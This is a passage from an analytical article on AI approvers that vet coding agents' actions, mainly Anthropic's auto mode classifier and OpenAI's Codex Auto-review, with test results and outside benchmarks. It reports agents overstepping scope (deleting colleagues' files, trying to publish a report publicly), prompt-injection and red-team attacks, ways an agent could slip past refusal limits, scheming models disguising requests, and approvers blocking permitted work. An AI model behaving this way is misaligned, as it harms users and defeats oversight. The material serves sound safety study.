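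Since March, Anthropic has restored some of the missing facts without relying on the agent to report them. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and gives the classifier the result. The classifier's input also includes whether the destination of a push is public or private. This is a sensible compromise because the classifier gets these facts without the agent's arguments or the contents of a stranger's web page.

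The classifier now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. This is a riskier addition, because the file is often part of the project, so someone who downloads a stranger's project may also get the stranger's instructions. Anthropic is more careful with the classifier's own settings and doesn't accept them from the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise come with its own permissions.

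A separate scanner checks tool outputs for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning, which may stop the agent from following the instructions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, planted instructions succeeded less often against auto mode than against the reviewing agent in OpenAI's Codex.

### When the agent delegates

The main agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that works from the main agent's instructions. Inside the subagent, those instructions look like messages from the user, which can mislead an approver that relies on the user's messages. If the main agent wrote "delete every branch on the server older than 90 days", the subagent's deletions would appear authorized even though the user had never asked for them. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, when it can still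 compare the instruction with what the user wrote.

Each of the subagent's actions goes through the same sequence of checks as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews what it did and, in the current version, its final report. It does this because planted instructions could have redirected a subagent whose task was harmless at the start. If the classifier finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning attached. The warning may keep the main agent from acting on a bad report, but it can't undo anything the subagent has already done.

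### After a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason, often just the name of the rule. Anthropic also instructs the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The user sees a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list, but the classifier checks it again when the agent retries it. Anthropic advises users to read the command itself when approving a blocked action, because the agent may have written the description next to it.

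After the classifier refuses 3 actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In March, Claude Code ended the run if it reached either limit with nobody there to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working in that case, but the blocked action still doesn't run.

These limits matter because a refused agent can try again, and the published miss rates are for single actions. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate for overeager actions. If an agent made three attempts at the same harmful result, and each independently had that chance of approval, the classifier would approve at least one about 43% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, and the agent usually finds a harmless alternative, so the risk is probably much lower. But agents sometimes respond to an obstacle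 with something worse. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was real tool calls by its own employees' agents, which show how often the classifier blocks actions it should allow. The second was real overeager actions, and the third was artificial attempts to leak data.

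| Test set | Actions | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode bearable to use. If all 10,000 real calls were harmless, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 850 of them, and the two stages together only 40. But the second stage accounts for most of the misses. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and the two together missed 17%, so roughly 10 percentage points come from actions that the first stage flagged and the second allowed. The second stage also accounts for about two-thirds of the missed data leaks.

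The classifier missed about 9 of 52 overeager actions, or 17%. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for that miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for attempted data leaks is narrower, at about 4% to 7%, but those attempts were artificial.

There are also two reasons to think the 17% is optimistic. People at Anthropic had noticed all 52 actions, either refusing them at the time or flagging them later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and to compare options for what the classifier should read, and a system tends to score better on cases used to build it. The test ran the classifier on Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Sonnet 5, so the current rate could be higher or lower.

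Even a low false-block rate adds up over a long session. At 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, found a refusal in about 10% of its sessions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may well be, but false blocks alone could produce the same percentage.

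### Inferring consent from "clean up"

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

The branch example shows how this can happen. Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier should block the deletion because the request is vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The rules also treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Here, the agent chose to work on the server and chose the pattern used to select branches for deletion.

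But a classifier could easily reach the opposite answer. It might flag deleting shared branches as dangerous, then check whether the user gave permission. The user asked to clean up old branches, cleaning up branches normally means deleting them, and the command deletes branches. Each step is reasonable, and the request is good evidence of the user's goal, but it doesn't establish that the user meant the branches on the server or agreed to lose colleagues' work.

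Anthropic's examples of actual misses follow this pattern. In one, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes proposed for a project), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite work on the server. In another, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

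An approver that understood requests better would still lack some of the information it needs. Yang and colleagues examined 143 actions by coding agents that went beyond what the user had authorized, and 132 of them broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files, and the agent included someone else's files. The test's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. An approver can guess at such a limit or block every action that depends on one, but blocking them all would stop a lot of legitimate work.

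When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the approvers made fewer mistakes of both kinds, which suggests that users could prevent many of these errors by being more specific. For example, "Delete my merged branches on this machine and leave the server alone" would leave the classifier much less to infer. A human approver has an advantage here because the programmer already knows which branches they meant, but Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers could not measure that advantage.

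Anthropic now requires users who approve something the classifier has blocked to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, as in "force-push this branch" rather than "you can force-push". An approval normally covers one action, unless the user says it is a standing approval. If the classifier follows this rule, it should less often apply an earlier approval too broadly.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until that person lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that the reason for it no longer applies. But Claude Code doesn't save the restriction as a rule, so the message containing it can be lost when Claude Code condenses the earlier conversation to make room in a long session. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) distinguishes instructions in a project file, which are preferences,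 from permission rules, which are controls. A limit stated in conversation is between the two, because the classifier enforces it, but only while the message remains in the conversation.

Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, which probably makes the consent problem worse. In the branch example, the agent could have asked "On your machine or on the server?", and the answer would have given the classifier the evidence it lacked.

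### From research preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. It presented the feature as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks and recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it knew too little about the user's systems. In a later article on containment, Anthropic described auto mode as one layer of defence to use inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

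Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier against them, mainly by giving it more context. Apollo repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, though it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

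The result on unseen attacks is better evidence than the combined rate, which includes attacks that Anthropic had prepared for. It shows that the improvement extended beyond those attacks. It is much weaker evidence about the 17% miss rate for overeager actions, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, whereas an overeager agent is trying to help and often has a user request that seems to support its actions.

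On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Hall (2026) reported the change the same day in *PSA*, an article on the news site 9to5Mac. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got a one-time prompt inviting them to switch. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

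Anthropic has since extended the auto mode default again. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, including Enterprise, and through every cloud provider. Soldani's handbook describes version 2.1.322, which was in use by 12 November. But organizations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, start in Manual mode. So do automated runs with no interactive user, where Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program is set up to grant it.

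Some of the classifier's default rules have loosened, and others have tightened. In March, the defaults blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch, which usually holds the official version of the code. They now allow such pushes within the project's own repository, and a team that wants a person to approve them has to add a rule. The classifier still blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. It has also gained many restrictions, such as limits on sending private code to public places and on using credentials that belong to the host machine rather than the user's task.

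Users can print the classifier's built-in rules to see what it will block. But Anthropic is moving many of the checks to its own servers, and it notes that the rules there can differ from the printed ones. An organization that uses the server-side check therefore can't read the exact rules its approver applies.

### Actions that stay with people

Anthropic has added hard denies, which are actions the classifier may never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an unauthorized outside destination. Even a user who clearly requests one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier most often made mistakes when judging consent, which it no longer needs to do for these actions, but it still has to recognize them. Organizations can add their own hard denies.

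By default, some destructive commands don't go to the classifier. If the agent tries to delete the user's entire home folder with the ordinary deletion command, Claude Code shows a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers. Claude Code also asks a person instead of the classifier when an organization requires human approval for a connected service or when a tool is marked as needing the user's own response, even if the action looks harmless.

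For everything else, Anthropic relies on users to follow its advice to review high-stakes changes to live production infrastructure themselves. This advice is harder to follow now than it was in March, when people had to choose auto mode and so had at least one occasion to think about whether it suited the job. Now they have to notice that a task is high-stakes and switch the mode off. Switching it off only helps if they then read the requests carefully, which many people evidently don't.

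Some experienced users do switch to manual approval. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. Anthropic chose the customers featured in the article, so they are not a representative sample, but the exceptions they make are still informative.

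Two of the others still check what the agent sends to other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request, he checks the review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, has set up auto mode so that it doesn't approve emails or Slack messages. He says he doesn't like Claude to act on his behalf when he is communicating with another person. He wants to approve even harmless, accurate messages himself, so a lower miss rate would not change his mind.

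## Codex Auto-review: a second agent at the sandbox boundary

Codex relies on its sandbox for most of its protection. According to OpenAI, the default sandbox lets Codex read files almost anywhere on the machine but limits writing and network access, and the operating system enforces these limits on every command and any program the command starts. Auto-review uses a second agent only to answer requests to exceed these limits, which the user would otherwise answer.

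Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, reviews most shell commands that change something, even inside the project folder. It would send the cleanup of temporary files to its classifier, while Codex would run it without review. Deleting old branches on a shared server requires the network, so Codex would normally ask its reviewer about that too.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer also handles edits outside the permitted folders, first visits to a website and calls to connected services that are set to need approval. Requests to operate another application on the user's computer still go to the user. Turning on Auto-review doesn't loosen the sandbox, so the reviewer gets only requests that would otherwise go to a person.

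Users can weaken this arrangement with their own rules. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found four layers of permission checks in Codex's July version, two of which had come to resemble Claude Code's. One layer is a set of rules that allow, forbid or require approval for commands based on their opening words. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed a command that launches another Codex with no restrictions. Auto mode suspends rules as broad as the `python` one. OpenAI instead warns users in its documentation not to write them, because they often remove the boundary that the reviewer is supposed to guard.

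### What the reviewer reads and weighs

The reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It doesn't see the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does.

Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice when it withheld the agent's explanations and tool outputs from its classifier. In the branch example, Codex's reviewer might learn from an earlier command's output that a colleague had worked on a branch yesterday, while auto mode's classifier couldn't see that output. But Codex's reviewer can also be exposed to instructions planted in a file or web page, and to the main agent's mistaken account of what the user wanted.

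The reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorized them clearly enough. It is meant to block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security settings broadly or persistently, and destroying things that may be unrecoverable.

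The default policy that the reviewer applies is in Codex's public source code. Companies can replace part of the policy with their own wording, which takes precedence over a user's.

### Why a separate agent decides

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains why OpenAI doesn't let the main agent approve its own requests. OpenAI optimizes that agent to complete the user's task, which pushes it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. An agent that needs one more download to finish a job is a poor judge of whether the download is safe. The reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run. Keeping that decision separate also makes the approval policy easier to test and improve.

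But the main agent is still under the same pressure, and it writes part of what the reviewer reads. OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game the reviewer. When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise has to stop and ask the user.

If the reviewer refuses three requests in a row within one turn, or 10 of the last 50, Codex ends the turn. Any request that isn't refused resets the count of consecutive refusals, so an agent could avoid the first limit by mixing harmless requests with dangerous ones, though the second limit makes that harder.

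Users can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which sees the user's approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. A company can therefore set a policy that the reviewer enforces even when an employee has approved the action.

### From 720 interruptions to 3

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720, about one in 14, needed approval, and each would have interrupted the user if approval were manual. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

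Interruptions therefore fell from 720 to 3, a factor of 240, which OpenAI rounds to "roughly 200x". Because the final number is so small, one more interruption would have reduced the factor to 180. OpenAI also cautions that the ratios depend on the task, the environment and the sandbox settings.

Almost all of the reduction in interruptions comes from the 713 approvals. Even if Codex had stopped for the user after every refusal, there would have been only 7 interruptions. An approver that allowed everything would have reduced them to zero, so the drop measures convenience, not safety. The same applies to OpenAI's "effective approval rate" of 99.93%, which counts the 9,280 unreviewed actions as approved.

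OpenAI also ran the reviewer on a sample of requests that its staff had approved in March 2026, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. People sometimes approve requests they should refuse, so some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct refusals rather than false blocks.

The snapshot doesn't show whether any of the 713 approved actions were harmful. If the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous requests, as it did in OpenAI's test of overeager actions, and all seven refusals were correct, then there were roughly 7.8 dangerous requests per 10,000 actions, of which the reviewer refused seven and approved 0.8. That would be tolerable for one programmer, but a company whose agents took a million actions a day would have about 75 dangerous approvals each day. The estimate depends on how well artificial test cases predict real ones.

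### What the tests measured

OpenAI used artificial cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test the reviewer properly.

| Test | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection, main categories | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Prompt injection, all categories | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| MonitoringBench (hard version) | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The overeager actions involved unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. The miss rate of 9.7% is lower than the 17% that Anthropic reported for auto mode, but Anthropic measured its rate on 52 real actions, and the two sets may differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases its sets contained.

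The reviewer caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, so the reviewer must have done considerably worse on those. If they made up two-fifths of the cases, for example, it caught only about 77% of them. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed these actions because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right, although someone whose files were deleted might disagree.

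MonitoringBench uses a more lenient criterion. The reviewer succeeds if it would refuse at least one action in a run, even if that action is harmless and it would have allowed the dangerous one.

OpenAI published no human scores for these cases, so the results don't show whether Auto-review catches more than a person would. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests people could score low, but it used different commands and a different approver.

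### What Auto-review can't see

OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee of security. It tested the system with attacks by people and by AI, and found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands the user hadn't authorized. It is working on fixes but doesn't expect this kind of system to ever offer certainty.

The reviewer also can't see actions inside the sandbox, where the agent can delete the user's work or write code that does harm when someone later runs it elsewhere. This gap comes from where OpenAI drew the boundary, so a person approving requests by hand in Codex would see the same 720 actions and miss the other 9,280.

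Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI says this risk needs other methods, including monitoring of the model's written reasoning, which the reviewer doesn't see. A human approver would have much the same difficulty with a request designed to look harmless.

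OpenAI combines the reviewer with other controls when its own staff use Codex. Administrators require the sandbox and can set limits that users can't override. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex also logs users' prompts, approval decisions and the results of actions. If security software raises an alert, another AI agent uses these logs to investigate and passes its analysis to the security team. People therefore still examine some of what the agent did, but only afterwards, which is too late to prevent harm such as a password leak.

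### The permissions of an employee

OpenAI's long-term aim is for agents like Codex to be trusted with the same level of permissions as employees. Trębacz and colleagues discuss this aim under the heading "Oversight in the Far Future", and add in a footnote that "far future" may mean as soon as late 2026. They call Auto-review a compromise that may not be the final form of oversight. It is less predictable than a fixed rule but can take context into account, and it is slower than unrestricted access but safer.

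OpenAI is still working on the sandbox boundary in late 2026. *Codex サンドボックスの内部* ("Inside the Codex Sandbox"; Bolin, 2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes protections in the software around the model as an addition to training and alignment. The release notes collected in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) list continued changes to the reviewer that month, as well as new documentation for rules that require fresh human approval before certain commands.

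Such rules are compatible with the aim, because employees' permissions are also limited. Many companies require a second person to approve large payments or changes to important code. An agent with an employee's permissions would still need approval for some actions, and the company would have to decide who could give it.

### The Trajectory Labs comparison

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's products against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results in August. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Trajectory Labs also tested the models without their approvers.

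| Share of attacks that succeeded | Without the approver | With the approver |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Most of the gap between the products therefore comes from the models rather than the approvers. The Claude models resisted almost every attack unaided, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. With GPT-5.6 Sol, successful attacks fell from about 137 in Full Access to 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of 69%. Some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox, which Full Access also removes.

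A 69% reduction is far below the 99.3% in OpenAI's test of the main prompt-injection categories. The attacks were different, and some may have succeeded without triggering a review.

Anthropic had not seen the test scenarios beforehand, but it had a stake in the result, which it published in the article announcing auto mode as the default. Trajectory Labs connected both products to its own browser tools, so it didn't test the safeguards in either company's browser extension. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks, where those safeguards might have helped. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test and shortly before Anthropic published, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the results. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply or a new test under the same conditions.

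Anthropic's perfect score is also less conclusive than 720 attempts would suggest, because the attempts repeat only 72 scenarios. With no successes in 72 independent scenarios, attacks could still succeed in as many as about 4% of such scenarios. Attackers can also look for scenarios that the test didn't include. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time.

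## An outside test of three AI approvers

Most measurements of auto mode and Auto-review come from tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran or commissioned. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues at universities in Toronto, Melbourne, Singapore and Beijing published an outside test of these two approvers and the one in Alibaba's coding agent Qwen Code.

The researchers gave each agent 372 cases. In 128 of these, a user asks for routine operations work: cancelling jobs, restarting services, deleting old artifacts (files left over from builds or experiments) or deleting branches. The other 244 are banking and Slack tasks with planted instructions. The researchers recorded every action that an agent submitted for approval and the approver's decision. They counted an action as out of scope if it named any target that the task's answer key did not allow the agent to change.

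The operations tasks come from AmPermBench, a benchmark that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They deliberately wrote requests that make the user's goal clear but not the limits of the job. When they ran the benchmark on auto mode in April, 81% of the out-of-scope actions went through. Some of these never reached the classifier, because 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Even among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

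### Why the miss rates don't rank the products

Yang and colleagues found high miss rates in all three products on the operations tasks.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

This sample gives no good evidence that any of the three approvers could tell out-of-scope actions from authorized ones. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the authorized ones, and Qwen Code's blocked 20% and 31%, so both blocked authorized actions more often. Claude Code's classifier blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorized ones, but these percentages come from so few actions that the difference could easily be chance.

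Each approver judged only the actions of its own agent, so Claude Code's top result in the table doesn't show that its approver is the best. Codex's agent submitted 84 out-of-scope actions and Claude Code's submitted 24, and nobody knows how Claude Code's classifier would have done on Codex's 84. The products also send different things for approval. Qwen Code checks every shell command. The researchers had Codex ask about commands that change something even inside the sandbox, although OpenAI's recommended preset lets those commands run there without approval.

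The ranking also depends on the measure. With Codex, 54 of the 128 tasks ended with an out-of-scope change, compared with 24 with Qwen Code and 13 with Claude Code. But Codex also had the most tasks end in exactly the right state (34%, against 25% for Claude Code and 21% for Qwen Code).

The prompt-injection cases don't show which approver is best at detecting out-of-scope actions either, because none of the agents submitted one in those cases. They show only how often each approver interfered with permitted work, which was about 12% of the time for Claude Code, 13% for Qwen Code and 0.7% for Codex.

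### Whose artifacts?

The agent that included someone else's files when it deleted old experiment files was doing one of these cleanup tasks. The user had asked it to delete experiment files from a range of tickets (numbered work items), and as far as the approver could tell, the command did that. When the researchers added to the request that the agent could delete only the user's own files and resubmitted the same command, the approver blocked it.

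A team leader closing a project might want everybody's artifacts deleted and would write the same request, so looking up the owner would not have shown whether the requester meant to delete other people's artifacts.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke unstated rules about whose objects the agent could change, which software component the objects had to belong to, or which environment the objects had to be in, such as the local or remote side of a repository.

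So the miss rates of 54% to 93% mostly measure how often an approver guessed wrong about a limit that nobody had stated. They are a poor measure of carelessness, though a wrong guess can still destroy a colleague's artifacts.

Out-of-scope proposals also became more common as requests became less specific. When the request named its targets, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Qwen Code did so in 3% of requests. When the request gave only a range of tickets and left out the word "my", Claude Code and Qwen Code each proposed one in 31% of requests, and Codex did in 75%.

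An experiment from July supports this. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 operations tasks in 32 versions each, varying how clearly the user stated the action, how precisely the user identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They turned confirmation off, so the agents had no approver, human or AI. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which the agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it touched the wrong object or went further than necessary.

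An unclear target lowered agents' accuracy the most. When the request identified a unique target and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time. With the vaguest targets, such as "the old one" where several objects fitted, this fell to 9%. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the figure from 51% to 29%. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as when the stakes were low (65.5%). The study used older models than Yang and colleagues did, so the exact rates may be out of date.

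### Stronger models and more context

The approver may be guessing, so Yang and colleagues tested whether a more capable model would guess better. They sent the recorded requests to a stronger model from the same company, without running the actions. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code.

For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24 when Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests that reached the classifier's second stage, where the model is supposed to reason about flagged actions. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so everything the first stage flagged stayed blocked. Anyone counting only misses would have recommended this setup, but it also raised false blocks in the prompt-injection cases from 23 to 134 of 224 authorized actions.

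Small differences in these counts mean little because the approvers don't always repeat their decisions. On the same 24 actions, Claude Code's default classifier had 13 misses in the original runs, and 10 and 16 in two later rounds.

The researchers also had nine models judge the same 227 actions using the same procedure, modelled on Qwen Code's approver. This is a fairer comparison of the models, though not of the products. The models missed between 29% and 87% of the out-of-scope actions. The setting that best separated out-of-scope actions from authorized ones still missed 29% of the former and blocked 30% of the latter.

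More context had little effect on detection overall. Across all the models, the miss rate was 58% when the approver saw only the request and the agent's commands, 62% when it also saw what the tools had returned, and 59% when the researchers added the current owner and status of each target. The rate of false blocks fell from 25% to 16%. Some individual models changed much more, and in opposite directions. With all the extra information, Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while that of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind Codex's reviewer, rose from 36% to 53%.

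### Stating the scope

The researchers then appended a statement of scope to each request and had the approvers judge the same recorded actions again. For one artifact cleanup, the statement permitted deleting only artifacts in the development environment that belonged to the user "alex" and to the component "auth".

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
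|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% (two runs) | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Making an approver stricter normally reduces wrong approvals but increases false blocks. Here both fell, although the drop in Codex's false blocks is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Once the approvers knew the scope, the extra context became useful. In the common procedure, stating the scope cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs cut them to 2%. The effect was clearest for job cancellations, where the command may contain only an identifier. An approver that knows the agent may cancel only Alex's jobs can't apply that rule without seeing whose job it is. Approvers missed 60% of these actions when they had the rule but no tool outputs, and 4% when they had both.

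Some of Codex's remaining misses have a different cause, which is how its reviewer weighs risk. The reviewer separately rates how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one of the two runs with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating, so it had usually understood the limit. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always mentioning that the action was reversible, small or contained. This is consistent with OpenAI's policy, which requires clear authorization mainly where the risk is high. But a user who writes "only Alex's artifacts" has excluded colleagues' files of any size.

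Finally, the agents reran the 128 operations tasks from the beginning, with a sentence added to state the scope. In these 384 runs, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks incomplete for other reasons. The improvement came from the added sentence rather than the approvers, which had no out-of-scope actions to catch.

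### The answer key in the request

Yang and colleagues derived the scope statements from the same answer key they used to score the approvers. One could object that the approvers' scores rose because the statements gave them information from the key.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a version of this objection in *Overeager Coding Agents*, a paper about how to build such tests. They argue that an agent that reads its permitted scope in the prompt only has to check its actions against the text, not infer the boundary. In 76 paired scenarios, deleting the paragraph that stated the scope raised the share of Claude Code runs with an out-of-scope action from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. These results suggest that including the paragraph undermines a test of whether agents can infer their limits, but also that it helps a user who wants to keep a colleague's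 files.

The objection is stronger against the size of the effect. When Qu and colleagues used a larger benchmark and also varied the request style, the files and other features, the effect shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. AmPermBench's tasks are built around ambiguity, so a scope statement probably helps much more there than in everyday work. Yang and colleagues present the lower miss rates as what approvers achieve when someone has stated the rules in full.

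This doesn't mean the improvement is an artefact of the marking. The statements gave conditions rather than a list of permitted objects, so the approvers still had to apply them, and sometimes failed. Experiments in which the added text didn't settle the answer also suggest that models can apply rules well once they know which ones matter. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested agents on office tasks such as paying an invoice, where company records determine whether the request is allowed. Each task has a permitted and a forbidden version with different records, and a model passes only if it completes the permitted version and does no harm in the forbidden one. On 12 tasks where even opening a record could be a violation, four models passed between 31% and 86% of the pairs. When the researchers told them which checks to make, but not the results, all four passed at least 97%.

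*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports a similar gain for models that check actions against written rules. Adding examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover improved detection in all 23 models tested and reduced false alarms in 21. In one of the better models, detection rose from 89% to 98%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 31% to 5%. Beno works for a company that makes approval software. The models that wrote the examples never saw the test cases, but they did see the rulebook used for marking, so the objection still partly applies.

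Other results suggest that models can still make many mistakes when told the permitted scope. *SudoBench* (2026) also pairs authorized and unauthorized versions of a request. Without information about authorization, the two versions look identical to the model, and models handled both correctly in only 5.8% of pairs. Stating the permitted scopes raised the figure from about 5% or 6% to about 50% in two groups of tasks. Even with such information, models sometimes refused permitted requests merely because the data seemed sensitive.

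### Recognizing danger and knowing what was permitted

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. In the outside test, the same product's classifier approved more than half of the out-of-scope actions. General knowledge of what commands do was enough to identify the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. In the outside test, the classifier also had to work out what the user meant to allow. Deleting a stale artifact is ordinary work, for example, but the user hadn't meant to include a colleague's.

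Codex's ratings show that an approver can assess risk yet fail to recognize unauthorized actions. Under the original requests, its reviewer rated 74 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as authorized. It blocked only seven, all of which it considered high-risk.

Neither figure predicts how often an approver will fail in ordinary use, where few commands are planted to cause harm and many requests are clearer than AmPermBench's. The 17% that Anthropic measured on real overeager actions is a closer estimate of that rate.

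The test also doesn't show that people would have done better, because Yang and colleagues included no human approvers. The user would have known which artifacts to spare, but that knowledge would have helped only if the approval prompt made clear whose artifacts the command would delete.

### What the user has to supply

An AI approver can take over spotting dangerous commands, but it can't discover limits the user hasn't stated. Somebody has to specify whose files, which environment and which part of the project the agent may touch. Unlike answering permission prompts, they can do this before the agent starts, and the user only has to write a project-wide limit once. Yang and colleagues recommend putting such limits in requests or standing policies, and having the system ask when the scope is uncertain.

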